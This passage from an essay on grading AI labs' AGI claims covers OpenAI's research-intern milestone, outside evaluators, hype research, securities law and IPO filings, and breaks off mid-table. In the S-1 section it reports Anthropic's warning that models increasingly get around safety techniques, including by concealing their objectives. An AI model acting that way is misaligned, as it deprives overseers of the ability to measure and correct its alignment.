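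Calibration has to be judged from many smaller forecasts that come due sooner. Five aren't enough, because a person whose "90 percent" claims come true only 70 percent of the time will still get all five right about one time in six. Out of fifty, that person would get about 35 right and a well-calibrated person about 45, a difference that is easy to notice. A lab could reach fifty within a year or so by publishing its odds each quarter on a dozen results, such as next quarter's benchmark scores or the share of research tasks its agents will finish unaided. Poor results on these forecasts would be a strong reason to discount the lab's predicted date for AGI, though good results wouldn't prove the date right, because long-range forecasting may be a different skill.

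### OpenAI's research intern

A milestone has an advantage over a distant forecast because people can grade it while the work is still going on. OpenAI's "research intern" is the best recent example to study because the company promised it publicly, reported on it on time, and released much of its data.

*OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) describes two deadlines that OpenAI set in October 2025: an AI research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first. By "intern", OpenAI meant a system that "can carry out" clearly specified research tasks with "human direction". Some of those tasks would take an experienced person a few days.

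The figure that attracted the most attention was 3.1 agent-workdays. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked, whereas before June their total running time had been less than the staff's working time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as "more than three days of research output" per human day, but that misreads the figure, which measures running time. An agent that runs for eight hours adds a full workday to the total even if it produces nothing usable or only does what a person could do in an hour.

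Success rates are closer to what the definition requires. OpenAI used another AI system to review researchers' sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and decide whether the agent had succeeded. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. Success rose at several task lengths between January and July. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

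OpenAI called its measurement efforts preliminary and expected the pace of research to grow more slowly than agent use, because other bottlenecks remain. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had far more computing power than in 2025. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents produced, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

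OpenAI published a follow-up on 18 November with more specific results. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed with no human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

These are large gains in seven months, but they also make the September claim harder to judge. The longer band ends at about one working day, while the definition of an intern includes tasks of a few days. If success kept falling with task length at the rate between the two rows, agents would finish roughly 20 percent of tasks lasting two to four days by themselves. That is a guess from two points, and the definition gives no success rate to compare it with. "Can carry out" might mean one time in five or nine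 times in ten. The definition also allows "human direction" without limiting how much. OpenAI may well have met its definition, but a much weaker system could have met it too.

The gains may be partly due to researchers learning what to delegate. Agents' success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users, according to *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026). If a team delegated only these two kinds of work, and monitoring rose from 20 to 40 percent of the tasks, overall success would rise from about 36 to 47 percent without any improvement in the agents. The mix of tasks at OpenAI did change, which The Rundown AI mentions as a caveat. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) instead stresses that agents failed three-quarters of the serving-code tasks.

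The staff's opinions were mixed. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, which suggests the agents are useful. But interviewees complained about the agents' research judgment and "AI slop".

Gear Live (2026) raised the most obvious objection, which is that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured it and graded the result. This doesn't make the claim false, and a company that only wanted good publicity would probably have left out the interventions. But OpenAI decided every doubtful question itself, including when to publish the definition. The September announcement links to the original goal but states the definition as what OpenAI means by the term now, so readers can't assume the company fixed it in advance.

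Outsiders can't compare OpenAI with its rivals on this evidence either. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. An agent could do well on one company's measure and badly on the other's.

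### The Superalignment pledge

An earlier OpenAI promise went much worse. In July 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. It gave the team four years and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised share.

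As written, parts of the pledge were better than the intern milestone. OpenAI promised a precise quantity, twenty percent of a known stock of chips. It also wrote that success would include convincing other researchers that the problem was solved, which gave outsiders a role in judging the result. But the pledge had no milestones between 2023 and 2027, and OpenAI did not publish how much computing power the team had received. OpenAI could therefore fall behind on the pledge without missing an official target.

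An assessor who wants to know how well OpenAI keeps its promises should count the goals it dropped as well as those it reached. Companies announce the goals they reach but tend to say little about the ones they drop, so a record based on announcements will look too good.

### Who does the grading

Gary Marcus, a sceptic, and Miles Brundage, an optimist, have bet on the ten tasks they drew up. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. He staked $20,000 for charity against Marcus's $2,000, so he would need about a 91 percent chance of winning to break even. Readers can calculate this probability from the stakes even if neither side states one. Because the two men wanted opposite outcomes, they each had reason to care about the wording, which they settled beforehand. Some tasks are still harder to grade than others. A computer can check whether an AI has translated a mathematical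 proof into formal code, but people will argue about whether a book is of Pulitzer quality.

Neither man can see what the labs have not released. In late 2026 two labs began giving outsiders internal access. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and that it could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, but it can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

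METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the value and limits of such access. METR measured Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and could state its main conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the points they would most like to check. They at least know that they are doing so, because METR had the right to disclose that redactions had affected its findings.

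The terms differ even for the same evaluator and lab. METR (2026) wrote the first draft of its summary of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and METR approved the final text. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development. An evaluator that discloses such terms is being honest about its position, but a text the lab could edit deserves less weight than one it could only redact.

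| Who grades | Example | What they can examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | OpenAI on its research intern | Everything | It gains from a pass |
| Parties to a bet | Marcus and Brundage | What is public | Some tasks are matters of taste |
| Outside testers | Epoch AI's staff tasks | Released models | They can't see internal systems |
| Embedded evaluators | METR at Anthropic | Internal systems and data | The company can redact the evidence |

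Outside testing is the easiest way to check a lab's own account. In the same month as OpenAI's follow-up, Hong found that no model met Epoch AI's employee standard on any of the tasks tested. Those tasks differed from OpenAI's, so the result doesn't refute the research-intern claim, but it is a good reason not to extend that claim to research work in general.

### What a gradable milestone needs

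OpenAI's next deadline is March 2028, for the automated AI researcher. Kahn describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision, but OpenAI has yet to say how anyone would recognise it. To make this or any other milestone gradable, a lab would have to supply:

- A definition, published together with the promise. If the lab changes it later, it should keep the old version public and grade itself on both.
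- A fixed set of tasks, or a rule for drawing them. Otherwise success can rise because people have learned to delegate the easy work.
- A success rate and a limit on human help. "Completes 60 percent of month-long research projects with no intervention" is gradable, while "can do research" is not.
- The score at the start, and the score of skilled people on the same tasks.
- A deadline, with the lab's own probability of meeting it. For a goal more than a year away, there should be dated stages in between.
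- A grader who gains nothing from a pass, can test the actual system, and can publish a verdict that the lab can't edit.
- A statement of what would count as a miss, and a commitment to announce one as prominently as a success.
- An argument that connects the milestone to AGI. A system could do excellent machine-learning research and still be unable to run an office, so the lab would have to explain why the first ability should lead to the second.

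## What aspirational language does in public

Most public statements about AGI are much less specific than a milestone that can be graded. Aspirational language is public wording that expresses what an organisation hopes or intends to achieve. OpenAI's mission to build safe AGI is an example, and Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" is arguably another. Such statements may give an assessor little to check, but they still change what other people do.

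Companies often make aspirational statements when they need something. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the form a company files before it first sells stock to the American public, but had not decided on the timing. Sam Altman published a long post about the company's vision for AI alongside the announcement, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). OpenAI's executives made their AGI statements of August and September less than three months later.

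### How a promise becomes a requirement

In the 1990s the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente studied why engineers and officials so often treat a hoped-for technology as something they have to build. He described a cycle that runs roughly like this:

1. Somebody promises that a technology will do something valuable.
2. Other people find the promise credible enough to put on their agendas, and they give its supporters money and time.
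3. The supporters break the promise down into requirements, such as a faster chip or a cheaper material, and more people start work on those.
4. A firm that stays out now risks falling behind, so an option has become a necessity. The results, good or bad, lead to new promises.

Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that came true partly because people acted on it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who went on to co-found Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and expected this to continue for a decade. He later changed the interval to two years. Chipmakers and their suppliers eventually wrote the trend into shared roadmaps, and thousands of people worked to schedules based on it. A lens maker, for instance, could use the roadmaps to see how fine a pattern its customers would need several years ahead.

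Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente reviewed this research in 2006 in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology*. They call expectations "performative", meaning that stating them helps to shape the future they describe. An expectation can attract resources, give researchers a direction, and let organisations that have never spoken to each other make compatible plans.

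Anthropic's plans show the last step of the cycle. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. By his reading, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue. A company that has signed such contracts needs fast progress to pay its suppliers, who have built their own plans around its orders.

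The effect on recruitment is harder to measure, but some cases suggest there is one. Ilya Sutskever told the New York Times in 2018 that he had turned down offers worth several times what OpenAI paid him. He was still well paid, earning more than $1.9 million from OpenAI in 2016, but the mission apparently mattered to him too.

Lawmakers also respond to promises. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and puts extra duties on its developer. Legislators would have had less reason to write such a rule if developers had described their models only as tools for routine tasks such as drafting emails.

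Borup and his co-authors also discuss who believes the promises. In his work on missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found a "certainty trough", in which the people who produced the knowledge knew its weak points and the people who only used it were more confident. If AI works the same way, investors and corporate customers should be more confident about AGI than researchers are. The evidence is mixed. Most of the researchers who answered the AAAI survey doubted that scaling would be enough to reach AGI, which fits the pattern. But in August 2026 Anthropic's staff were far more optimistic about AI discoveries than the American public, which doesn't fit unless the public counts as a third, more distant group.

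### The case for stating the goal

If a company means to build AGI, the public is better off knowing. A lab that called itself an office software company while working toward machines that could replace its customers' staff would be harder to regulate, and its employees could not make an informed choice about taking part. A stated goal also gives critics a standard to hold the company to, as OpenAI's Charter has done.

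Statements about the future can also give people time to prepare. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that Claude was producing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that this was leading toward recursive self-improvement. They said recursive self-improvement had not yet arrived but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". A warning that a product may soon be dangerously powerful also advertises the product. Fortune (2026) noted that the timing was awkward because the company, valued at almost $1 trillion, was urging an industry-wide pause while preparing to sell shares.

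We can't judge whether the warning is right from the motive, though. Favaro and Clark gave a figure for the present and kept it separate from their forecast, so readers could reject the forecast and still learn from the figure. A company that waited until nobody could accuse it of hype might warn people too late.

Ambition can also be well founded. For years many people in the launch industry doubted that reusing rockets would be profitable. By March 2026 SpaceX had made about 650 orbital launches, over 540 of them with reused boosters, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A rule against unproven claims would have barred the promise of reusable rockets too. But that promise had a clear test of success, since everyone could see whether a booster had landed.

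### The case against it

Grand goals make whatever a company is selling seem more important. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, told investors its potential AI market was worth $26.5 trillion, or 93 percent of its total potential market. Its AI business took in $3.2 billion in 2025, about one part in 8,300 of that market, and made an operating loss of $6.4 billion. SpaceX disclosed these results in the same filing, but an investor thinking about $26.5 trillion may spend less time asking whether Grok, xAI's model, is better than its rivals this year.

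Aspirational language can also make a product's current limits harder to see. A manager who hears that AGI has arrived would not expect a system that fails more than half the tasks on a benchmark of office processes, as GPT-6 Astra did.

A pure aspiration can't be shown false. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2040, a lab can still say it is on the way. This is acceptable in a mission statement, such as a hospital's mission to heal the sick, but it becomes a problem when a company offers its mission as evidence of progress or uses it to justify a share price.

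### What studies of hype have measured

Whether hype works depends on its purpose, but it seems to help with funding. In a 2024 paper in *PNAS*, Hao Peng and colleagues analysed tens of thousands of funded and unfunded grant applications to two American government agencies and a Danish foundation. Applications with a larger share of promotional words were up to twice as likely to be funded. This is a correlation, and the more promotional applications also tended to contain more innovative ideas, so reviewers may have been responding partly to the ideas. Scientists do nothing wrong when they describe good work enthusiastically.

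Investors have sometimes responded to as little as a new company name. Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that changed to internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. Their shares beat the market by about 74 percent over the ten days around the announcement, and the gain was similar whether or not a company had much to do with the internet. This was near the top of a bubble, so the result probably overstates the effect of a name change in ordinary times.

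Exaggeration in press releases can also spread to news stories. In a 2014 study of health research, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories. The table shows how often the news stories contained exaggeration.

| Kind of exaggeration | When the press release exaggerated | When it did not |
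|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58 percent | 17 percent |
| Claims about cause and effect | 81 percent | 18 percent |
| Applying animal results to people | 86 percent | 10 percent |

The study was observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the difference, but journalists who work from a press release could easily repeat its errors. More surprisingly, the researchers found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage. If AI news works similarly, a lab could drop its least supportable claims and lose very few headlines. I wouldn't assume it does, because a claim that AGI has arrived is much bigger news than an overstated diet study.

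The way a system is described can change how people judge it. In a 2023 experiment, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 310 people talk to the same type of mental-health chatbot after telling each person that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. People who expected a caring system rated it more trustworthy and more effective. The study measured impressions after short conversations, but it is a good reason to be careful about describing a chatbot as nearly human.

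Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported in the *Journal of Marketing* in 2025 that people with lower AI literacy were more willing to use AI, largely because it seemed magical to them. This was true even though they tended to think AI was less capable. Talk of an approaching AGI could easily increase their awe.

The evidence is reassuring on the common worry that AGI talk distracts people from present harms. In three preregistered survey experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) had a total of 10,800 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation. Immediate harms remained the larger concern throughout. However, reading a few headlines is a much weaker experience than years of news coverage,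 and the study measured what the public worries about, which may differ from what governments spend time on.

### The Human Brain Project

Europe has funded one large scientific promise of this kind. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED audience in Oxford that it was possible to build a human brain in a computer within ten years. The Blue Brain Project, which he ran at the Swiss university EPFL, was simulating small pieces of rat brain. In January 2013 the European Commission chose the much larger Human Brain Project as one of two research "flagships", each worth up to €1 billion over ten years.

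What followed looks a lot like van Lente's cycle. A project meant to simulate a brain needs supercomputers and software first, so experiments on how people think come to seem optional. In 2014 the project's leaders dropped a group of cognition laboratories from the plan for the next phase. That July more than 150 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and its management. They called for an independent review and threatened a boycott, and hundreds more researchers added their names. Many of the signatories thought that nobody yet knew enough about the brain to simulate a whole one.

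In March 2015, a mediation committee largely agreed with the critics, including that the project had raised unrealistic expectations. A broader board took over running the project from a three-person executive committee that included Markram. The project's main aim became building shared tools for neuroscientists.

By the time the project ended in September 2023, it had cost about €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. Its researchers had made a detailed three-dimensional atlas of the human brain, an online research platform called EBRAINS, and personalised brain models that doctors were testing as a guide to epilepsy surgery. They had not simulated a human brain. In 2015, Markram and colleagues had published a digital reconstruction of a piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 nerve cells, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

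The project failed to deliver what was promised in 2009 but did fairly well against its later aims. Europe may never have spent €600 million on an atlas and some software without that promise, but if so, the project got the money by misdescribing what it would buy. The promise also distorted the work for a while, since the leaders cut the cognition research to fit it.

AI labs are in a stronger position than Markram was, because they sell products that people find useful and their models have improved quickly. But the neuroscientists had an advantage over anyone who doubts a lab's direction, because the Commission was paying and enough public pressure could make it order a review. Private investors can refuse to buy shares, or sue if a company misled them, but they usually can't force a company to let outsiders examine whether its goal makes sense.

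### Puffery, opinion and fact in American law

American courts don't require companies to prove statements they consider "puffery", praise so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, but became a misleading statement of fact when paired with advertisements comparing the chain's sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut hadn't shown that the claim affected what customers bought. The phrase "on the path to AGI" might similarly be puffery in a speech but a more definite claim beside a chart of test results.

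The examples in this table are invented, and the right-hand column simplifies the law.

| Kind of statement | Example | When investors may have a case |
|---|---|---|
| Puffery | "We are building the future of intelligence" | Rarely, unless the context makes it specific |
| Opinion | "We believe our research will lead to AGI" | If the speaker doesn't believe it, if it contains a false fact, or if the company leaves out facts that make it misleading |
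| Forward-looking statement | "We expect to have an automated researcher by 2028" | Seldom if the company adds meaningful warnings, but more easily in an initial public offering |
| Fact | "Our agent handles 90 percent of orders by itself" | If it is false and would matter to a reasonable investor |

The Supreme Court set out the rule on opinions in *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes, had written in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later accused it of taking illegal kickbacks. Investors sued under Section 11 of the Securities Act, which can make a company liable for a misleading registration statement even if it didn't intend to mislead.

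Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can still mislead investors with a sincere opinion by leaving out facts. An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" in a formal filing will assume that somebody looked into it, so the statement may be misleading if the company consulted no lawyer and didn't say so. To show that an omission was misleading, investors have to identify particular missing facts, which Kagan acknowledged is not easy. A company also doesn't have to disclose every fact that points the other way.

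Suppose a company wrote in its prospectus, "We believe we are 80 percent of the way to AGI." If its executives had no method for arriving at the number, investors could argue that the company should have disclosed this. The company would probably answer that "AGI" is too vague for anyone to rely on. That defense might work, though it would be embarrassing for a company whose mission is to build AGI.

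Outside registration statements, investors usually have to rely on Rule 10b-5, a broader anti-fraud rule, and show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that one part of this rule lets investors sue over half-truths but not over pure silence. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared silence to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them only that he had dessert. A lab that quotes a 99.9 percent score without mentioning that it used a special harness looks more like it is telling a half-truth, provided the harness would matter to investors.

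Since 1995, a "safe harbor" has given public companies extra protection in private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, such as predictions. A company is generally protected if it labels the prediction as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock-market regulator, can still bring its own case. Congress also excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public.

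That exclusion matters a great deal for AI companies, because they have the most reason to talk about the distant future at their IPO, when investors have the shortest public record to check those claims against. But specific warnings can still protect a prediction in a prospectus under "bespeaks caution", a similar doctrine that judges developed before 1995, and the SEC can create further exemptions. In September 2025 the SEC also stopped objecting to companies going public with rules that require shareholders to take such disputes to private arbitration. If AI companies adopt these rules, courts may get few chances to decide what a claim about AGI means.

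Regulators have brought cases over false AI claims, but about simpler things:

- In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the SEC $400,000 in total over claims about AI that they weren't using as described.
- In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its drive-through ordering system. Presto had said the system eliminated human order-taking, but people had to help with the vast majority of orders.
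- In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. Saniger had raised more than $42 million for an app that supposedly completed purchases with AI. According to prosecutors, its true automation rate was effectively zero, and contractors in the Philippines did the work.
- The same month the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, acted against Workado. The company had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, and independent testing put it at 53 percent on general writing.

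In all of these cases the regulator could compare a claim with what the product did at the time. No similar record, such as a count of drive-through orders, can test a company's claim to be "on the path to AGI". A small company that exaggerates what its product does is therefore in more legal danger than a large one that exaggerates its progress toward AGI, even though the large company's claim may influence far more money. A claim's legal safety is also no sign that it is true, since vagueness is one of the things that makes it safe.

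### AGI in stock-market filings

OpenAI once put AGI directly into a warning to investors. On an earlier version of the page about its structure, it advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". The warning was admirably blunt, but it also suggested that the company might be about to change the world economy, which could attract investors.

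Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed an S-1. The cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), from a week later, gives the company's purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The wording fits Dario Amodei's dislike of the term AGI and sets no threshold for success.

Anthropic hedges heavily elsewhere in the filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the section on risk factors runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). It also warns that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because the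 models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

Mills calls these the wildest IPO risk factors in history. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Both can be right, because Mills was comparing the risk factors with those of other companies going public, and Mowshowitz was comparing them with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, which is much more definite than "could pose".

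The length and drama of these warnings are weak evidence of how close Anthropic is to its goal. Lawyers have good reason to list every danger, because an IPO doesn't get the safe harbor and specific warnings are the next best protection. Anthropic's statements about the present are more useful. It says its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Making this claim in a registration statement without evidence would be a real legal risk, so it deserves more weight there than in a speech.

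The filing is also written for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus, written for the public. Securities law requires a company to disclose what could hurt its shares, so a danger to the public appears in the filing mainly when it could also cost investors money.

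SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026) is less cautious in tone. Its glossary has no entry for AGI, but it defines ordinary AI as technology that enables machines to "comprehend reality" and "exhibit creativity". Many researchers would dispute that present systems comprehend reality. The glossary also defines a frontier model as a leading-edge language model "such as Grok", so Grok counts as a frontier model by definition. Elsewhere, the filing describes Grok as among the most advanced frontier models, and investors should ask for the comparison behind that claim.

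SpaceX makes a claim that outsiders can check, which is much more useful than a mission statement. It states that Grok reached "frontier-level performance in scientific reasoning" within two years of its first release, faster than other leading developers had reported, as measured by a benchmark called GPQA Diamond. But GPQA Diamond consists of fewer than 200 multiple-choice science questions, and xAI started after other labs had shown that large language models worked. A company that starts late can reach a fixed score quickly by using what others have learned.

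The filing's most ambitious goal is better defined than AGI. SpaceX hopes that humanity will reach "Kardashev Type II status", which it defines as using the full energy output of the Sun. That is about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly 20 trillion times what people use now. The goal has a clear end point, and progress toward it can be measured in watts. It still doesn't help an investor value the shares, because a precise goal is useful only with some evidence that current work leads to it.

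SpaceX is more careful about nearer goals. It expects to start deploying AI satellites "as early as 2028", which sets no deadline. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the filing warned that the plan relied on unproven technologies, and describes this warning as far more cautious than Musk's public statements. SpaceX also cautions investors "not to place undue reliance" on estimates such as the $26.5 trillion market figure.

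Investors have also complained about what SpaceX left out. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that four days after SpaceX's shares began trading, in an IPO that raised $75 billion, a shareholder group told the SEC that the company's paperwork didn't mention the departure of xAI co-founders after the merger. SpaceX had written that "we believe" its computing infrastructure, its model and its access to data from X gave it a significant strategic advantage. Under *Omnicare*, investors could argue that losing the people who built the model undermines that belief. SpaceX could reply that it listed only its computers, model and data, and claimed nothing about its staff.

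OpenAI would have the hardest prospectus to draft of the three, because its Charter defines AGI and its executives have attached a percentage and a date to it. Remarks to the press can also end up in a filing. In 2004 Google had to add to its prospectus the text of a *Playboy* interview with its founders that appeared shortly before the IPO. An assessor should compare any OpenAI prospectus with what Altman, Brockman and Mark Chen said in August and September 2026. If the prospectus includes the 80 percent figure and the method used to reach it, the claim will be much better than it was in an interview. If the figure is missing, the company's lawyers may have found nothing to support it, though cautious lawyers also cut true statements.

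## Wording a claim to match its evidence

A company's lawyer asks whether a sentence could get the company sued. The researcher or press officer who writes the sentence also has to ask whether the evidence supports it, and can check by answering six questions before publishing it:

1. **Kind.** Does the sentence state an intent, give a date, or make a claim about direction, stage, distance or arrival? If it does two of these things, it should become two sentences.
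2. **Definition.** What does "AGI" mean here, and would the company have used the same definition last year?
3. **Measure.** What did somebody measure, on which system and in which harness?
4. **Evidence.** Which results support the claim, who produced them, and which results point the other way?
5. **Confidence.** How sure is the company, and how many informed people disagree?
6. **What would change it.** Which result would make the company weaken or withdraw the claim?

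If the writer can't answer one of these questions, they can say so or make a weaker claim that doesn't need the answer. For example, a writer who has no measure of progress can give a statement of intent instead of a percentage, which would be meaningless without a measure.

The question about confidence is probably the hardest, because people understand words such as "likely" very differently. Climate scientists can't measure the climate of 2100, and astrobiologists can't visit planets around other stars, so both groups have worked on how to express confidence.

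### How the climate panel reports uncertainty

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for the world's governments. Its working groups used to describe uncertainty in different ways, so in July 2010 a team drew up common rules. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, separate three things that people often run together:

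- the evidence, which authors rate as limited, medium or robust according to its type, amount, quality and consistency
- the degree of agreement, which they rate as low, medium or high
- the likelihood of an outcome, for which each term has a numerical range

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99 to 100 percent |
| Very likely | 90 to 100 percent |
| Likely | 66 to 100 percent |
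| About as likely as not | 33 to 66 percent |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33 percent |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10 percent |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 1 percent |

Authors rate their confidence from "very low" to "very high" based on the evidence and the agreement. Confidence is different from probability, since a statistician can have very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. Authors also write a "traceable account" of how they got from the evidence to their rating, so that a reader who disagrees can find the step to dispute.

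Several of the panel's rules would improve statements about AGI. When a quantity is ambiguous or nobody can measure it, as with the distance to AGI, authors should describe only the evidence and the agreement, without giving a confidence level. When they know the direction of a change but not its size, they can give their confidence in the direction alone. They should not write "about as likely as not" when they have no idea. When one finding depends on another, they should rate the two separately. For example, a lab might be fairly sure that language models would lead to AGI if they could keep learning after training, but much less sure that anyone will get them to do so.

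Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates can stay too close to earlier figures. One remedy is for each person to write down an estimate before the group talks. Mark Chen and Greg Brockman of OpenAI both put the company 80 percent of the way to AGI, but Brockman gave the number publicly first. Their agreement would be better evidence if each had written down an estimate without knowing the other's.

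### How people read the words

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped approve the phrase, meant odds of about 65 percent, but learned that a State Department official had taken it to mean much lower odds. When he asked the colleagues who had approved it with him what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

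A published table of terms doesn't reliably prevent this, because most readers don't use it. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested the IPCC's probability terms on laypeople in 24 countries and 17 languages. Only 27 percent of about 10,000 people read the terms as the IPCC intends, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. The share rose to 40 percent when people also saw the numbers. Most people underestimated the high probabilities and overestimated the low ones.

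Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2012), in *Never Say "Not"*, found that people agreed less about the meaning of negative terms such as "unlikely" than about that of positive terms such as "likely". A press officer who expects a product to miss its deadline should therefore write that it is "likely to be late" rather than "unlikely to be on time".

In a paper for an IPCC meeting (2016), David Budescu advised putting numbers beside words like "likely" and letting authors narrow the range when the data allow it, as in "likely (65–75%)". A lab could do the same. "We think there is a 70 percent chance" is harder to misread than "we will likely", and people can score it later. But numbers only partly solve the problem, because 60 percent of readers still misread the terms with the numbers in front of them.

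A claim that gives a probability should also explain where the number came from. In *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, Dethier (2023) points out that the IPCC calculates some likelihoods with frequentist statistics, which concern how often a method would go wrong over many repetitions, and others with Bayesian statistics, which concern how strongly to believe something. He concludes that the IPCC's likelihood terms express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis, according to some method. The problem would be worse for AGI, where an executive's hunch and the output of a forecasting model can both be reported as "70 percent".

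### A scale for signs of life

Astrobiologists worry instead that the public expects a yes or a no. In *Call for a Framework for Reporting Evidence for Life Beyond Earth*, Green, Hoehler and colleagues (2021) argue that this expectation makes useful early work look like failure and damages trust when a claim turns out to be wrong. James Green, then NASA's chief scientist, and his colleagues proposed a seven-level Confidence of Life Detection scale, partly modelled on the one NASA uses to rate how ready a technology is to fly. Each level records how far scientists have checked a finding.

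The table applies the scale to two famous cases. In one, researchers reported in 1996 that a Martian meteorite, ALH84001, contained possible traces of microbes. In the other, astronomers reported phosphine, a gas that living things produce on Earth, in the atmosphere of Venus. The ratings for the meteorite come from Green and colleagues, and those for Venus come from *Life on the Edge* (Arthur, Nicholson and Mayne, 2025).

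| Level | What scientists have done | Martian meteorite | Phosphine on Venus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detected a signal that life can produce | Yes | Yes |
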